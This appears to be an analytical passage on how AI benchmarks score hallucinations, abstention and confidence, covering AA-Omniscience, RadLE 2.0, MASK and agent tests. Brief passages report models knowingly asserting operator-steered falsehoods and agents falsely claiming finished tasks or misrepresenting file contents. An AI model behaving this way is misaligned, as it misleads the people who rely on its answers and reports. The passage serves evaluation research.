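| Cost of an error | Gemini 4 Carbon | Claude Fable 5.1 |
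|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 68 |
| 1 | 54 | 46 |
| 3 | 45 | 2 |
| 9 | 18 | −130 |

Carbon is the better choice once the penalty for an error exceeds about half the credit for a correct answer. It still scores above zero at a penalty of 9, whereas the four models that Kalai and colleagues tested at that penalty all scored below zero without their fix. The question sets differ, so this isn't a clean measure of progress. Nobody told Fable 5.1 the penalty for an error, so the results also don't show that it can't work at a stricter threshold.

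Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%, but it isn't among the top three by net score, so it must have answered fewer than half of the questions correctly. A company that chose a model by hallucination rate alone would get one that often declines to answer.

These figures are not the error rates that a typical user would see, because the questions are deliberately hard and most users ask easier ones, often with a search tool available. There are also only about 70 questions on each topic, so the error rate of a model like Fable 5.1 on a single topic is uncertain by about 10 percentage points in either direction.

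Artificial Analysis includes the test in its Intelligence Index, a weighted average of nine evaluations. Accuracy on AA-Omniscience counts for 10% of the index, and 1 minus the hallucination rate counts for another 5%. This weighting can remove the reward for learning. Suppose the knowledgeable model in the invented example learns the answers to 1% of the questions, all of which it used to decline. The extra accuracy adds 0.1 points to its index, but its hallucination rate rises from 86% to 88%, which cancels the gain. If it instead declined 1% of the questions, all of which it now gets wrong, it would gain about 0.12 points. The index therefore encourages developers to raise the confidence threshold of a model that knows a lot and seldom declines, though the effect is much weaker for a model that already declines often.

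### A threshold that moved between versions

Developers describe their pre-release tests in documents called system cards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, includes results on the public AA-Omniscience questions. Anthropic ran the test on Mythos 5.1, which has the same weights as Fable 5.1 but lacks its extra safeguards for topics such as biology and cybersecurity.

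Mythos 5.1 declined to answer less often than its predecessor, Mythos 5, and gave both more correct and more incorrect answers. Its net score was 0.57 on a scale from −1 to 1, higher than any other Claude model except Mythos 5. Mythos 5 scored slightly higher, but the difference was within the error bars.

If the net score hardly changed, the newer version must have given about as many extra wrong answers as extra right ones. The simplest explanation is that the model's confidence threshold fell, so it now gives answers it used to withhold, and about half of those are right. The counts aren't proof of this, because the two versions may also differ in knowledge.

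One of two versions with the same net score can still be worse for some users. In an invented example, the older model gets 70 of 100 questions right and 13 wrong, and the newer one gets 74 right and 17 wrong, so both have a net score of 57. The error rate among answers given rises from 16% to 19%. If an error does three times as much harm as a correct answer does good, the value of the answers falls from 31 to 23. An operator with strict requirements who upgraded because the scores were equal would get a worse system.

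The net score of 0.57 is uncertain by about 0.04 to 0.07 because the public set has only 600 questions. Artificial Analysis published the original questions in November 2025, and the training data for Mythos 5.1 runs to June 2026, so the model may have seen some of them. When Artificial Analysis launched version 1.1, it found almost no difference between results on public and private questions across 86 models, but the public questions in that version were new.

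Safeguards can also change which model answers. When Anthropic's classifiers flag a request to Fable 5.1, the system can pass it to an older model. In its system card tests, Anthropic used Opus 4.8 for flagged cybersecurity requests and Opus 5 for flagged biology requests. The leaderboard entries for Fable 5.1 are labeled "Default Fallback", which presumably refers to this arrangement, so some answers credited to Fable 5.1 may come from models with different thresholds. An operator who calibrates a threshold on such a service needs to know which model wrote each answer.

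### Movement in other models

Hallucination rates have fallen in some other developers' models and risen in others. The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*, a news article from 2026, reports that Meta cut the hallucination rate of Muse Spark 1.1 by nearly half because the model declines to answer more often. Grok 4.5 has a higher hallucination rate than its predecessor, which the article attributes to greater knowledge combined with greater confidence in its wrong answers. The higher rate alone can't confirm that explanation, because the rate can also rise when a model learns the correct answers to questions it used to decline.

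*Behold Mythos!* reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 ranked first among all tested models on both the AA-Omniscience index and accuracy when it came out, but only 15th on hallucination rate. A high overall score is therefore weak evidence of caution. Operators can't assume that a newer or more capable model will decline to answer more readily than the one it replaces, so they have to count its refusals and errors again.

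AA-Omniscience records only whether a model answers, so it can't show whether any confidence the model states is accurate. Humanity's Last Exam requires models to state their confidence. Artificial Analysis runs HLE-Diamond, a revised version with 1,000 questions, and prompts each model for an explanation, an answer and a confidence score. It publishes the results as accuracy scores for the whole set and for its reasoning and knowledge halves. Calibration could therefore be computed for each model on that leaderboard without further queries, using the confidence scores already collected.

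### False claims that don't come from missing knowledge

A model can also state something false that it would reject if asked directly. MASK tests for this by recording a model's stated belief, then checking whether the model contradicts it under pressure from a user or the operator's instructions. Anthropic ran 904 MASK prompts on Mythos 5.1 and found that it contradicted itself more often than the Claude models released since Mythos Preview. The increase came from cases where the operator's instructions steered the model towards a false claim, such as that aliens built the pyramids. In its written reasoning, the model recognised that the claim was false but went along with it because it considered the request low in harm.

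Thresholds based on word probabilities can miss such errors, because a model whose instructions call for a false statement may write it with high probability, which produces a high score. A second prompt that asks whether the claim is true, without the original instructions, has a better chance of catching the error. Testing current models on AA-Omniscience would not reveal the problem, because its prompt does not pressure the model to say anything false.

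### Radiologists and models on the same scale

A test from Ashoka University in India compares models with human experts and records the confidence that both report. *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (Datta, Buchireddygari and Kaza, 2025) introduced the first version, which measured the accuracy of diagnoses from 50 CT scans, MRI scans and X-rays chosen to be difficult, and classified the models' errors.

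Models' accuracy on these cases improved quickly. Radiologists got 83% right and trainees 45%, while the best model in September 2025, GPT-5, got 30%. Two months later, *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues, 2025) reported 51% for Gemini 3.0 Pro through its web interface. Through the programming interface, the model averaged 57% over three runs, which ranged from 52% to 60%.

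RadLE 2.0, a radiology benchmark from July 2026, has 200 cases, and The Decoder reports results for 16 models and a panel of radiologists. Each answer comes with a confidence rating from 0 to 4. A high-confidence diagnosis earns full points if correct and loses the same number if wrong, while "I don't know" earns zero. The radiologists scored 988.7 of a possible 2,000 points, and the best model, Claude Fable 5, scored 758. The team has announced a full paper with an analysis of costs and types of error.

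Confident errors had a large effect on these results. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest accuracy among the models, nearly matching the radiologists, but it didn't have the highest confidence-weighted score. Several of the top commercial models gave many wrong diagnoses with high confidence. Open models and models trained for medicine attempted almost every case and were often wrong. According to the research team, several models would have scored much better if they had declined more often. Under this scoring, declining helps only when an answer is more likely to be wrong than right, so many of these models' diagnoses had less than an even chance of being correct.

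Models with different error rates can get the same total score. The maximum is 2,000 points, or 10 per case. Fable 5's 758 points could come from 69% correct and 31% wrong diagnoses, all at full confidence, or from 38% correct diagnoses at full confidence, with the model declining every other case. A hospital could let a model with the second record report its diagnoses unchecked and send the remaining cases to a radiologist, but it couldn't do that with the first.

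Based on these two possibilities, luck in the choice of the 200 cases could move the total by about 260 points in either direction for the first system and about 130 for the second. The radiologists led by 231 points. The comparison is more precise than these margins suggest because both sides diagnosed the same cases, but the exact size of the lead isn't reliable.

The scoring may also fail to reward honest statements of moderate confidence. The published description covers high confidence and "I don't know". If the levels in between win or lose proportionally fewer points, an answer worth k points with a probability p of being right has an expected score of

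$$pk - (1-p)k = k\,(2p-1).$$

A diagnosis with a 60% chance of being right has an expected score of 2 points at the full stake of 10 and 1 point at a stake of 5. The best strategy is to state full confidence whenever the chance of being right is above one half and to decline whenever it is below. Such a score tests whether a system has a sensible threshold at 0.5, but it isn't a proper scoring rule.

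The team also computes a handover index, which combines how reliable a model's own answers are, how many cases it handles alone and how well it passes uncertain ones to a specialist. Muse Spark 1.1 ranked first on this index. Of the three measures, the index is the closest to the decision a hospital faces, because it includes the option of human review. The cases are much harder than a normal day's work, so neither the radiologists' nor the models' results indicate the error rate to expect in a clinic.

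### Tasks with many steps

Models now often work as agents, which take many steps with software tools before returning a result, and they can report that a task is finished when it isn't. Anthropic checks for this in an automated audit, in which other models run Claude through about 4,100 simulated investigations and score its behaviour. Mythos 5.1 falsely claimed to have completed a task, and misrepresented inputs such as the contents of a file, less often than earlier models did. The scores run up to 10 and are useful for comparing Claude models with one another, but they don't measure the probability that a task is done when the agent says it is.

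Public tests of agents mostly measure whether they succeed. AA-Briefcase, which also counts towards the Intelligence Index, has 91 tasks from simulated business projects that last several weeks. The agent can work for up to 500 turns, then either submits its files with a short summary or uses a separate tool to give up. Artificial Analysis tells agents to give up only if a task is truly impossible: "Do not use it to escape difficulty." It doesn't ask them for the chance that their work is correct, so the results can show which agents do the best work, but not whether an agent can tell its good submissions from its bad ones.

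Another part of the index, AutomationBench-AA, does penalise harmful mistakes. It has 657 office tasks in simulated versions of products such as Gmail and Salesforce. An agent earns credit for the share of objectives it completes, but it gets zero for the task if it breaks a guardrail, a condition that was true at the start and was supposed to stay true. Because the score can't go below zero, an agent with a 90% chance of breaking a guardrail still scores better on average by attempting the task than by skipping it. In a company's real systems, the harm from such a mistake could far outweigh the benefit of finishing the task.

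Harvey LAB-AA, a test of legal work, is similarly strict about false claims. It has 120 tasks, and three models judge each document the agent produces. A document that meets every criterion still gets no credit if it contains a material hallucination. Like conformal factuality, the test fails a whole answer for one serious false claim. But a failed document and a missing one both score zero, so the agent again loses nothing by submitting doubtful work.

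AA-Omniscience is the only one of the nine evaluations in the Intelligence Index whose scoring rules clearly rank declining to answer above a wrong answer. Kalai and colleagues similarly found in 2025 that nine of their ten benchmarks gave no credit for "I don't know". The Intelligence Index, a widely used ranking, now gives some weight to abstention, but AA-Omniscience counts for only 5% of the total and covers short factual questions. On longer tasks, where an undetected error can do the most damage, agents that always submit something still have an advantage in the main public scores.
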